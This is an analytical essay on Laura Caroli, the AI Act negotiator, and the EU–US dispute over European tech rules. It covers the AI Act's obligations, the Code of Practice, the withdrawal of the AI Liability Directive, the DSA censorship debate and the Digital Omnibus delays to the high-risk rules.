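# Laura Caroli on the EU AI Act and the transatlantic dispute over tech regulation

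## Who Laura Caroli is and which European laws are in dispute

Laura Caroli is a technology policy specialist who helped negotiate the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. She then spent about a year at a Washington think tank explaining European tech law to Americans, while transatlantic relations were getting worse. The Trump administration and several large American companies argued that EU rules on AI, online platforms, competition and personal data unfairly burden American firms, and that the platform rules amount to censorship. European officials answered that the rules apply to anyone who does business in Europe. Caroli mostly shares the European view, but much of her record on the subject consists of interviews in which other people do most of the talking, so separating her opinions from theirs takes some care.

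### Career

Caroli holds a doctorate in geopolitics from the University of Trieste and worked in Rome for an Italian parliamentary committee and the think tank Italianieuropei. She then advised Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat in the European Parliament, for ten years from 2014. According to her Tech Policy Press biography, *Laura Caroli*, her work for Benifei ranged from consumer protection to defence, and she co-led the AI Act negotiations "at technical level".

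Benifei was one of the Parliament's two co-rapporteurs for the Act. A rapporteur is the elected member who drafts the Parliament's position on a bill and defends it against the other EU institutions. Between the politicians' meetings, their staff go through the text article by article, settle what they can and pass the rest back to the politicians. Caroli did this staff work. William Fry's *Inside the AI Act*, an Irish law firm's podcast page, mistakenly calls her a co-rapporteur, a post only a member of the Parliament can hold. She is a very good source on why the text reads as it does, but a less direct one on the political bargains made above her.

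By November 2024 she was a senior fellow at the Wadhwani AI Center, the AI policy programme of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. She had left a year later, when Jedidiah Bracy of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interviewed her about the changes to the AI Act that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. Bracy wrote in *Former AI Act negotiator Laura Caroli on the proposed EU Digital Omnibus* that she had recently moved back to Brussels. The following April, Soares (2026) quoted her in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* as a former co-negotiator of the Act and named no current employer.

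### How the EU makes its laws

Caroli's replies to American critics often depend on which EU institution has which powers. Christel Schaldemose, the Danish member who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Digital Services Act, outlined the lawmaking process for her in CSIS's *EU’s Perspective on Digital Regulations* (2025). The European Commission, the EU's executive, sends a proposed law to the Council, where ministers represent the 27 member states, and to the Parliament, whose 720 members are directly elected. Each works out its own position, and then the two negotiate a common text. The process takes about a year when it moves quickly.

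Once a law is in place, the Commission oversees how countries apply it and enforces some of it directly, but it cannot change the law alone. Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for justice and consumer protection, said in CSIS's *The Future of Transatlantic Digital Collaboration with EU Commissioner Michael McGrath* (2025) that "we propose and then the co-legislators decide". The co-legislators are the Parliament and the Council. In August 2025, when companies were asking for a delay to part of the AI Act, Sioli said in CSIS's *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025) that the date was part of the legislation, so the Commission could only propose to move it. Caroli then explained to her American audience that the Parliament and the national governments would have to negotiate any postponement.

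So the Commission cannot repeal a European law on its own, whatever American officials offer in a trade negotiation. This protection is limited, because the Commission chooses when to propose an amendment and can withdraw a proposal that the co-legislators have not yet adopted. It also decides how hard to pursue the largest platforms and AI developers, and it can slow an investigation without a parliamentary vote.

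### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates most AI according to its use. Caroli describes the Act as product safety legislation in CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, her analysis of an early draft of the Code. The maker of a risky AI system, like the maker of a toy or a lift, has to ensure that it meets certain requirements before selling it. Most AI is outside these requirements. Sioli put the unregulated share at 90 percent of the market, which seems to be a rough estimate, and added that the Act exempts research and development.

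The AI Act as adopted prohibited eight practices, including social scoring and the use of AI to recognise emotions in workplaces and schools. A ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

**High-risk systems** are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Some are components of products that already have to meet safety rules, as in robot-assisted surgery. Others have uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or helping decide who gets a loan. The developer must manage the system's risks, check the data used to develop it, keep technical documentation and make sure a person can oversee it. The developer must then assess whether the system meets the requirements. Sioli told Caroli that companies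 mostly do this assessment themselves.

Technical standards are supposed to make compliance easier. European standards bodies turn the Act's general requirements into practical rules, and a company that follows an approved standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities treat it as compliant unless they have reason to think otherwise. Caroli pointed out to her CSIS audience that American companies take part in writing these standards.

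**Transparency duties.** A company that offers a chatbot must tell people they are dealing with a machine, and developers must mark AI-generated content so that others can detect it. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it. Caroli told Schaldemose in February 2025 that the labelling rule would not apply until August 2026 because labelling still had no established method or standard.

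**General-purpose AI models.** The Act's use-based rules do not fit a model that can perform many different tasks, so the Act gives developers of such models separate duties. Under Article 53, all of these developers must document the model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The requirements are lighter for open-source models.

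Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion calculations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. In November 2024 Caroli wrote that only a handful of models met the threshold.

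Developers can show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission received from independent experts in July 2025. Sioli compared it to a checklist. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties, but it has to explain how it meets them and should expect more questions.

The questions come from the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. According to the Commission, the Office can evaluate models, demand information and apply sanctions, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems. The Office also promotes innovation, a role that is often missed in American discussions. By Sioli's count, at least three of its six units work on innovation policy and funding.

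The Act as adopted in 2024 set these dates and maximum fines. The percentages are of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and for large companies the limit is the higher of the two amounts.

| Rules | Original date of application | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | €15 million or 3% |
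| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

The Digital Omnibus pushed back the dates for high-risk systems that Cooley (2025), an American law firm, had set out for its clients. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The AI Office could act against developers of new general-purpose models only a year after the rules began to apply, as Malta's data protection authority noted in IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). That year ended on 2 August 2026. Two days earlier the EU launched a new enforcement team, Fortune (2026) reported.

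### One American company, two products

Suppose an American company with $10 billion in annual revenue sells two products in Europe, a chatbot that runs on the company's own large model and a tool that ranks job applicants. The AI Act covers anyone who puts AI on the European market, so it applies to this company even though its headquarters are in the United States.

For the model, the company must comply with Article 53. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the company must also notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. It can sign the Code of Practice or show compliance in another way. The chatbot must tell users they are talking to a machine, and its output needs a machine-readable mark. Neither product needs a licence from a European regulator.

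The hiring tool requires more paperwork because it is high-risk. Before selling it, the company must test it, check whether the data could produce discriminatory rankings, write the documentation and complete the self-assessment. The European employer that buys the tool also has duties, such as assigning someone competent to oversee it. If the company then added a feature that reads applicants' emotions from video interviews, it could not sell that feature for hiring at all, because the Commission's guidelines extend the workplace ban on emotion recognition to recruitment. The maximum fine would be about $700 million for the banned feature and about $300 million for breaking the high-risk rules.

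The high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before their start date unless the developer later changes it significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline in 2030. Caroli told Soares that a hiring system, for example, might stay outside the Act indefinitely if it was sold early enough.

### The other three laws

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to act on illegal content when someone notifies them of it, and to give users reasons when they remove a post. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year whether they create systemic risks, for example to public health or elections, and reduce the risks they find. Most of the large services affected are American and fines can reach 6 percent of global turnover, as Richard Wennberg noted in CSIS's *Does the EU’s Digital Services Act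 Violate Freedom of Speech?*

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets competition rules for "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses can hardly avoid, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It restricts how they favour their own services and requires them to open some of their systems to rivals. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover. The DMA can also affect which products Europeans get, though the two sides may disagree about the cause. When Apple held back its Siri AI from the EU in 2026, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) that nothing in the DMA was blocking it.

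The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations may do with personal data, and fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide turnover. American technology companies hold a great deal of data on Europeans and often send it to the United States. The GDPR requires a legal basis for these transfers, and since 2023 many companies have relied on an agreement called the Data Privacy Framework. McGrath told Caroli that such data flows underpin more than a trillion euros of transatlantic trade and investment.

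### How to read Caroli's record

Caroli's views are clearest in what she has written under her own name, such as the CSIS analysis of November 2024. She also wrote an article with Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Journalists have quoted her directly, including Miller (2025) in *Concerns over 'Americanized' versions of EU AI law overblown, EU's Caroli says*. She also speaks for herself as a podcast guest. The first of her two podcasts with Bracy, from IAPP (2024), covers the obstacles in the AI Act negotiations and how the law differs from the GDPR.

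The three CSIS interviews are harder to use as evidence of Caroli's own views, because as the host she often puts American accusations to her guests. She spoke to Schaldemose on 26 February 2025, two weeks after US Vice President J. D. Vance had attacked European tech regulation in Paris. She then interviewed McGrath on 13 March and Sioli on 28 August. When she asked Schaldemose whether Europe was "really backtracking on freedom of expression", she was relaying a charge Vance had made in Munich after his Paris speech, so it would be wrong to quote the question as her own doubt.

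Caroli's summaries of her guests' answers are also weak evidence of her own views. Schaldemose argued that platforms had removed a lot of content under their own community standards, while users thought EU law had banned it. Caroli replied that it could "actually be the fault of the platforms themselves" that speech was limited. She may well agree with Schaldemose, but she may only have been repeating the answer for the audience.

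Elsewhere in the same conversations she clearly speaks for herself. She explained the AI Act's labelling rule without prompting, and she recalled a motto from the DSA debates, that what is illegal offline should also be illegal online. She also asked whether the very large platforms under the DSA were all American. When Schaldemose mentioned TikTok, Caroli remarked that this was interesting for the audience. As a former parliamentary adviser, she very likely knew the answer already and probably asked because she wanted Americans to hear it.

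Caroli has more authority on the AI Act than on the DSA. She negotiated the AI Act, so she knows it in detail and has some stake in its reputation. She told viewers that she had experienced the DSA "from the outside".

None of the three interviews includes an American critic. All the guests had helped to write European digital law or were responsible for carrying it out, so the audience hears the American case in Caroli's paraphrase. She told McGrath, for instance, that people could construe the DSA as directed against American companies. Before he replied, she answered that complaint herself by adding that she knew the Commission was also taking action against Chinese companies.

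## The American case against European tech rules and Caroli's replies

### Vance in Paris

Vice President J. D. Vance set out much of the American case in a speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. Earlier summits in Britain and South Korea had concentrated on the safety of advanced AI. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead, and warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He added that safety concerns do not all "go out the window", a caveat quoted in Hodges's approving opinion piece, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025).

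He criticised two European laws by name, the DSA and the GDPR. He objected to the DSA's rules on "taking down content and policing so-called misinformation". He said that stopping an adult from reading an opinion the government considers misinformation was quite different from protecting a child from a predator. Under the GDPR, he said, smaller firms have to pay for endless legal compliance or risk massive fines, and some simply block European users. Although the speech was about AI, he did not mention the AI Act, and his examples came from older laws on platforms and personal data.

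Vance also argued that strict rules help the companies that already dominate a market. When "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask who will benefit. A large company can spread the cost of a compliance department over billions in revenue, while the same paperwork might put a start-up out of business. This is a fair criticism of the GDPR, and McGrath more or less accepted it a month later, when he told Caroli in their CSIS interview that the Commission would look at lighter record-keeping for organisations with fewer than 500 people. The argument is weaker against the DSA, because a platform's obligations under it grow with its size. The AI Act is somewhere in between, since its strictest model duties apply to a handful of developers, but a ten-person company that sells a hiring tool also has to meet the high-risk requirements.

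Caroli reported in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* that 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the summit's final declaration. Britain and the United States refused. The British government wanted more practical detail on global governance and more on national security, while the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

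Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, spoke directly after Vance, who left without hearing her. Caroli saw his departure as a symbol of how far apart the two sides were on AI policy, but called it odd because von der Leyen had also chosen to talk about action and optimism. Von der Leyen said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and announced €50 billion to add to the €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged. Emmanuel Macron, the host, described a European model of AI that protects intellectual property, creativity and children. Caroli noted that he left out fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, on which the Commission had based its AI policy since 2020. She thought the Trump administration clearly agreed with this change of emphasis.

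She meant this as criticism. The most advanced models had become far more capable since the British summit, she wrote, and "so have the risks and the need for guardrails". Her criticism therefore applied to European leaders as well as Vance. During the summit the Commission also announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a proposed law on compensation for harm caused by AI.

Caroli's summary of Vance's Paris speech is slightly stronger than his text. She wrote that he had accused the DSA of forcing American companies towards censorship, but in Paris he used that word only for authoritarian governments and for what AI companies might do to their users. He applied it to Europe three days later.

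### Censorship

At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February, Vance said the threat to Europe that worried him most came "from within". His *Remarks by the Vice President at the Munich Security Conference* (2025) include the phrase "digital censorship", which Caroli later put to Schaldemose, but he used it once, in passing, and never mentioned the DSA. Most of his examples were decisions by national authorities. Romania had annulled a presidential election, German police had raided people suspected of posting anti-feminist comments, and a court in Britain, which is outside the EU, had convicted a man who prayed silently near an abortion clinic.

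Vance concluded that free speech was in retreat across Europe. Wennberg's article for CSIS cites the Global Expression Report 2025, which gave the United States 85 out of 100, France, Germany and Italy about the same, and the Nordic members of the EU more than 90. Scores for a single year cannot show whether free speech is retreating, but these make it hard to present Europe as much less free than America.

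The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee has a much better case against the DSA. It subpoenaed ten technology companies for their correspondence with European officials and published a first report in July 2025. Its 2026 staff report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II*, starts from the fact that most large platforms apply one set of content rules worldwide. Separate rules for each country would be expensive, require platforms to track where their users are, and be easy to evade with a virtual private network. So if the European Commission gets one of these platforms to change its rules, the change also affects what Americans can post.

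The committee's best evidence is about TikTok, which began editing its worldwide Community Guidelines in 2023. An internal summary from March 2024 described the changes as "mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act". The new rules covered "coded statements" that "normalize inequitable treatment", and misinformation that undermines public trust. These categories are far vaguer than illegal content. The staff also quote internal Google emails showing that employees did not think the company "really" had a choice about joining the EU's supposedly voluntary code on disinformation.

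Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market until 2024, wrote to Elon Musk in August of that year, shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. He wrote about "spillovers" of American speech into the EU and threatened to use the Commission's full "toolbox". The Commission treated this as Breton's own initiative. But the committee also obtained emails from May 2024 in which TikTok asked whether Vera Jourova, a Commission vice president, wanted to discuss preparations for European elections only or for the American one too. The Commission answered that she wanted to discuss both.

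The report has obvious weaknesses. It prints only selected documents, and it inserts the word "global" when quoting Commission advice that platforms should continuously review their "[global] community guidelines". Much of the correspondence is about COVID-19 and predates the DSA, so it shows more about how the Commission behaves than about what the law requires. The report also calls the €120 million fine on X in December 2025, the first under the DSA, a punishment for defending free speech, but the violations it describes concern the meaning of X's blue checkmarks and researchers' access to data, and have little to do with removing posts. The TikTok summary is stronger evidence for the report's case.

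Schaldemose replied to Vance a year before this report, so she could not respond to the documents. In CSIS's *EU's Perspective on Digital Regulations with the Lead Negotiator* (2025), she called his criticism "completely off". She mainly argued that the DSA lets each country decide what is illegal. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but legal in Denmark. If someone reports a post denying the Holocaust, X has to remove it in Germany but can leave it up in Denmark, where people who object would have to argue with its author.

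Schaldemose said the law does not prescribe how platforms reduce the systemic risks that legal content can create. She gave the example of young people who search for healthy food and end up seeing only posts about anorexia and self-harm. If that happens on a large scale, the platform must stop recommending the posts to young users, but it does not have to delete them.

Caroli then asked about Meta, which had announced in January that it would abandon fact-checking. Schaldemose answered that platforms do not have to check facts, but that one which stops must do something else with "the same kind of impact". The committee objects to a similar requirement. Its report quotes Prabhat Agarwal, the Commission's head of DSA enforcement, telling platforms that if they departed from the election guidelines, they would need measures that were "equal or better". Platforms can choose the method, but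 the regulator judges the result, which may include how many people see a lawful post.

McGrath was blunter, telling Caroli that he completely rejected the charge and saying several times that the DSA was not about content moderation. The latter claim goes too far because, as Wennberg points out, the duties on systemic risk extend beyond illegal content to "harmful" material such as disinformation. A platform can hardly reduce that risk without deciding which posts to remove, label or show to fewer people.

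The TikTok summary also undermines Schaldemose's attempt to blame removals on the platforms' own community standards. If a company rewrites its standards to comply with the DSA, European law is at least partly responsible for what it then removes.

Caroli's summary of one of Schaldemose's answers has a similar problem. She said that companies can do whatever they want in the United States and only have to follow the DSA in Europe. That is right about the law, but Wennberg explains that companies might still remove posts everywhere because this is cheaper than blocking them in one country, and because removing a doubtful post is safer than risking a fine. He added, however, that a world in which European standards govern American speech "may not reflect current realities".

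Caroli made her best argument by comparing the DSA with American policy. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, had just opened an inquiry into platforms that take down posts without letting users appeal. She said this "looked really familiar" from the European debates about empowering users. The DSA lets users challenge such removals, so it protects some speech from the platforms even if it also pressures them to restrict other speech.

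### Unfair treatment of American companies

On 21 February 2025, a week after Munich, Trump signed the White House memorandum *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025). In it, he accused foreign governments of adopting digital rules that are "more burdensome and restrictive" for American companies than for their own. He promised to respond with tariffs and other measures to any fine, tax or other burden that was discriminatory, disproportionate or designed to transfer significant funds or intellectual property from American companies. He also ordered an investigation into whether EU or British policies encouraged American companies to undermine free speech.

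Most of the detail in the memorandum is about digital services taxes, which France, Italy, Spain and several other countries charge. These national taxes are unrelated to the DSA or the AI Act. Trump named no EU regulation in the memorandum, but in the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Issues Directive to Prevent the Unfair Exploitation* (2025), the White House promised "scrutiny" of the DMA and the DSA. Trump and Vance had already complained that EU policies target companies such as Apple, Meta and Google, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI*.

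Another, more radical aim in the fact sheet is for American products and services to be "governed by the United States of America, not foreign governments". Taken literally, this would rule out even a European law that treats all companies equally. McGrath's reply seems decisive. He told Caroli that the US government expects European companies to follow American rules when they do business in America, and that Europe expects the same of American companies in Europe.

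Caroli prompted McGrath and Schaldemose to address the question of discrimination. McGrath said the rules are "blind as to the origin or nationality" of a company. Schaldemose said about 23 platforms, including Chinese, Middle Eastern and European ones, were large enough for the strictest DSA duties.

But pointing to the Chinese companies does not really rebut Trump's charge that Europe treats American companies worse than European ones. A law that burdened American and Chinese companies but spared European ones would still do that. The European platforms on the list are much better evidence against the charge, but Schaldemose mentioned them almost as an afterthought, without naming any.

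A law can also be neutral in its wording and still fall mostly on American firms, as the DSA does. Whether that amounts to discrimination depends on which companies are compared. A European social network that grew to 50 million monthly users in the EU would have the same duties as Instagram, so in that sense the law treats like companies alike. An American official could reply that no such network exists, and that European lawmakers knew whom they were regulating when they set the threshold at 45 million. But that figure is a tenth of the EU's population, so it looks more like a round number than one chosen to target particular companies. The administration does not have to prove intent anyway, because the memorandum covers burdens that are merely "disproportionate".

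The Commission could still use its discretion to enforce neutrally worded rules unevenly. Its first DSA fine was against an American company, but one fine is weak evidence of a pattern.

Schaldemose also said that European lawmakers had deliberately copied the American practice of making fines large enough to deter, and that a company that follows the rules has nothing to fear. Caroli called the American inspiration "a very powerful message". Schaldemose's second point holds where the rule is clear, as when a court has already found a post illegal. It holds less well for systemic risks, because a platform cannot be sure in advance that its measures will satisfy the Commission.

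Schaldemose also recalled that American companies "all welcomed" the DSA while Parliament was negotiating it. She was there, but the companies were lobbying her, and companies often say polite things about a law they expect to pass anyway.

Schaldemose called the idea of tariffs "stupid and unreasonable" and said that the EU would retaliate and consumers would pay. Caroli ended that interview by saying that threatening tariffs only has repercussions for consumers. This leaves out exporters, and also that governments make such threats because they sometimes win concessions. By the time Caroli interviewed McGrath on 13 March, the two sides were already exchanging tariffs, though over steel and aluminium. McGrath said that the European measures matched the American ones in value and went no further. Neither interview covered the digital services taxes.

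### Whether the rules hold Europe back

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argued that European regulation mostly hurts Europe. Its *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* blamed Europe's lack of competitiveness on many layers of restrictive digital policy, of which the "complicated" AI Act is the latest. It said these layers have discouraged innovation and investment, and that authoritarian states will fill the gap if Europe holds back American companies as well. American business also liked Vance's message, and Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called his move away from safety a "much-needed paradigm shift".

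The AI Act cannot have done much of this damage. Its first bans took effect nine days before Vance spoke, and R Street describes a failure that goes back a quarter of a century. Investors may have held back because they expected the Act, but the argument must depend mainly on older rules.

The history of platform law does not fit this argument very well. Schaldemose explained that the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 exempted platforms from liability much as Section 230, the equivalent American law, still does. The largest American platforms grew up under these similar rules, while Europe produced nothing on the same scale. Strict platform regulation came too late to explain this, though other European laws, on employment or data protection for example, may have got in the way.

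In reply, Caroli told McGrath that some people always present regulation as the main obstacle, "but there's also a lack of investment". By saying "also", she added a cause without denying that regulation was one. McGrath agreed that European capital markets are much shallower than American ones and said that a huge amount of European money sits in low-yield accounts.

Sioli went further in her CSIS interview that August, saying she did not see the AI Act as an impediment. She blamed the fragmentation of European markets, especially for labour and capital, which makes it hard for a company to grow across 27 countries. The biggest platforms therefore developed in the United States. Platforms bring cloud computing and large amounts of data, which developers need to train AI models, so Europe's delay in platforms led to a delay in AI. She added that Europe has nothing as concentrated as Silicon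 Valley.

This explanation is plausible, and it covers the years before the AI Act, which R Street's does not do very well. But Sioli runs the office that oversees part of the Act, and her evidence that the Act is harmless was weak. She pointed to more than 76 expressions of interest in building "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. These don't commit anyone to spending money, and governments were offering to pay part of the cost. They show that European companies want computing power, but they are little help in judging whether the Act puts off start-ups or their investors.

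The European guests were more convincing when they acknowledged problems with EU regulation. Schaldemose said that "we have a tendency to make big laws", and Caroli agreed. McGrath called reducing the burden on companies one of the Commission's two main priorities. They would have little reason to say this if regulation cost nothing. But R Street did not estimate how much investment the rules had cost Europe, and Sioli did not estimate the cost of fragmentation, so their exchange cannot show whether the rules or fragmentation matter more.

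Fragmentation is partly a matter of regulation. McGrath explained that an entrepreneur with a company in Malta may have to set up another one to trade in Denmark, because each country has its own company law. The Commission planned to address this with a European law offering a single legal form valid throughout the EU. Sioli defended the AI Act in the same way, saying that the alternative might have been 27 national AI acts. The strength of that defence depends on how many member states would have passed their own.

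## Whether American pressure changed the AI Act

Europe loosened several of its AI rules in the year and a half after Vance's Paris speech. The Commission dropped the AI Liability Directive, the Code of Practice became weaker between drafts, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules. American officials and companies had wanted lighter rules, but so had many European companies and governments. European pressure seems to have mattered more than American pressure in the postponement, which was the largest change.

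### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI, which is difficult when only the defendant understands the system. On 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke, the Commission listed it for withdrawal in its annual work programme. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) recounts that the Commission's stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement".

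In their CSIS interview a month later, Caroli asked McGrath why the Commission had chosen that moment, and then checked that she had understood his answer. McGrath said the work programme was the normal occasion for clearing out stalled proposals, and that the decision "wasn't a response to any event or any geopolitical context". Caroli said there had been a lot of confusion among observers. She did not say she believed in a link herself.

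McGrath is almost certainly right about Vance's speech. The commissioners adopted the programme the same day and are unlikely to have rewritten it in response. But they could still have wanted to avoid a quarrel with a three-week-old administration that was plainly hostile to European tech regulation.

The Commission's explanations also varied. Virkkunen denied American pressure in a Financial Times interview and said the aim was to make Europe more competitive by cutting red tape (Gülen, 2025). In April she told members of the European Parliament that each country would have implemented the directive differently (Euronews, 2025). That is true of any directive, and the Commission knew it when it chose that form in 2022, before Virkkunen joined.

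Still, the proposal already faced opposition. The Parliament's internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary and wanted it rejected, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. McGrath told Caroli that there was more opposition among the member states. But Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing work on it. In IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, attributed the "sudden U-turn" to industry lobbying.

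American opposition may have made the AI liability directive easier to drop, but the proposal had enough opponents in Europe to fail without pressure from Washington. Some lawmakers and member states tried to save it, but the Commission dropped it anyway, as Kroet (2025) reported that July in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*.

### How the Code of Practice became weaker

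The case for American influence is strongest for the Code of Practice, and it rests more on the role of companies than on that of the White House. Seventeen independent experts wrote the Code with the AI Office, and model developers, civil society groups and others commented on the drafts. The largest developers, most of them American, had the most at stake and the technical knowledge the experts needed.

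Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, described how the Code changed between drafts. Under the first two drafts, developers of the most capable models were to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The first also covered large-scale disinformation, which the second replaced with large-scale manipulation, such as election interference. In the third draft, published in March 2025, risks to democracy and fundamental rights were only "for potential consideration", so a developer could follow the Code without testing for them.

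Current and former lawmakers who had worked on the Act wrote to Virkkunen in protest, saying they had never intended these risks to be optional. The first signatory was Benifei, Caroli's former employer. He told Meyer that there was American pressure but that it would be "very naive" to think concessions could satisfy the Trump administration. He also said that the Commission's experts had listened and that he expected improvements.

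Benifei was well placed to know what the law was meant to require, but less able to know why the experts had changed the draft. He offered no direct evidence that pressure from Washington was the reason. American companies had increased their lobbying at the same time, and the experts may simply have accepted some of their objections.

### Caroli and Uuk's case against delay

In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, Caroli and Uuk (2025) asked the Commission to resist calls for a pause. Their article appeared on 10 July, hours before the Commission published the final Code. They wrote that the Code, which was due by May, was late "partly due to mounting criticism from US tech companies and the Trump administration", but did not say how large that part was. They disclosed that the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, had taken part in drafting the Code.

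Most of their article is about European opponents. On 30 June, 33 start-up founders and investors complained that the Code was incomplete and that companies could not comply with rules that did not yet exist "in workable form". On 3 July, 46 chief executives of leading European companies asked for a two-year pause in the high-risk rules and the general-purpose model rules. Caroli and Uuk pointed out that one of the executives, Arthur Mensch of the French AI developer Mistral, had said three months earlier that regulation was not Europe's problem. They also called some of the criticism "propaganda".

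They replied that the duties are in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, which companies could already read, and that the Code only helps companies show that they comply. This is legally correct, but it does not fully answer the founders. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how, which is why the EU wanted a Code. Developers had about three weeks to study the final text of the Code before the duties applied.

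That would have been a serious problem if the AI Office could have fined them in August 2025, but it had to wait until August 2026. Caroli and Uuk expected that if a company chose its own way of complying, the Office would talk to it first and investigate only later.

They also wrote that companies had known the date since at least June 2024, which they gave as the month the Act was published. The Parliament and the Council signed the Act that month, but the Official Journal published it on 12 July 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which later amended the Act, gives 1 August 2024 as the date it entered into force. The mistake hardly matters, because companies still had more than a year's notice.

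Caroli and Uuk also argued that only a handful of companies face the strictest duties, and that many of these already followed similar practices. Several had signed the safety commitments that governments and developers agreed in Seoul in 2024, and had published their own safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched best practice. Caroli and Uuk admitted that company frameworks were weaker on transparency and copyright, where the requirements apply to every developer of a general-purpose model, but they thought any company could meet these requirements if it wanted to.

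This is a good argument against the claim that the Code would be ruinously expensive. It is a weaker argument for making the duties binding, since a company could say it was already behaving responsibly. But companies can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient. Caroli and Uuk did not make this point explicitly, but they did say that a delay would penalise companies that had prepared in good faith. A company that had hired staff and documented its models would have spent money that a competitor betting on a postponement had saved.

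American critics focused on the content of the Code. CCIA, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Apple, considered the Code a disproportionate burden. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Even if Meta was right, its objection was a reason to comply in another way, which the Act allows, not to postpone the Act.

But Meta's choice not to sign the Code had a downside. Caroli and Uuk described the Code as voluntary but warned that threatening not to sign would harm a company by eroding regulators' trust. Sioli was gentler when Caroli asked her about this in their CSIS interview, saying there would be nothing "particularly unfriendly" about the extra questions for companies that didn't sign.

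More than 25 companies had signed the Code by then, including, according to Sioli, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed too, while Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Most of the big American developers signed despite their government's hostility to European regulation, and Mistral signed within weeks of its chief executive's request for a pause. The signatures support Caroli and Uuk's view that companies could live with the rules. But they may also reflect how much the companies had already won, since Caroli and Uuk themselves called the final Code "substantially weakened".

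The experts had held workshops for model providers alone, and civil society groups got nothing equivalent. Caroli and Uuk found this understandable, because the companies would have to implement the rules. But the workshops gave the companies a direct way to change the text without relying on the White House.

### The Digital Omnibus

The general-purpose model rules took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned, and pressure for a delay shifted to the high-risk rules. On 19 November the Commission proposed postponing these as part of the Digital Omnibus. The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The amendments came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for hiring tools and other Annex III systems.

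| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, new | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's power to fine model developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

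The 46 chief executives had asked for a two-year delay to the rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They got 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems and nothing for general-purpose models. Pressure from Washington would more likely have produced the opposite result, because the strictest duties on general-purpose models fall mostly on American companies. The delay helped American firms that sell high-risk systems, but it also helped their European competitors.

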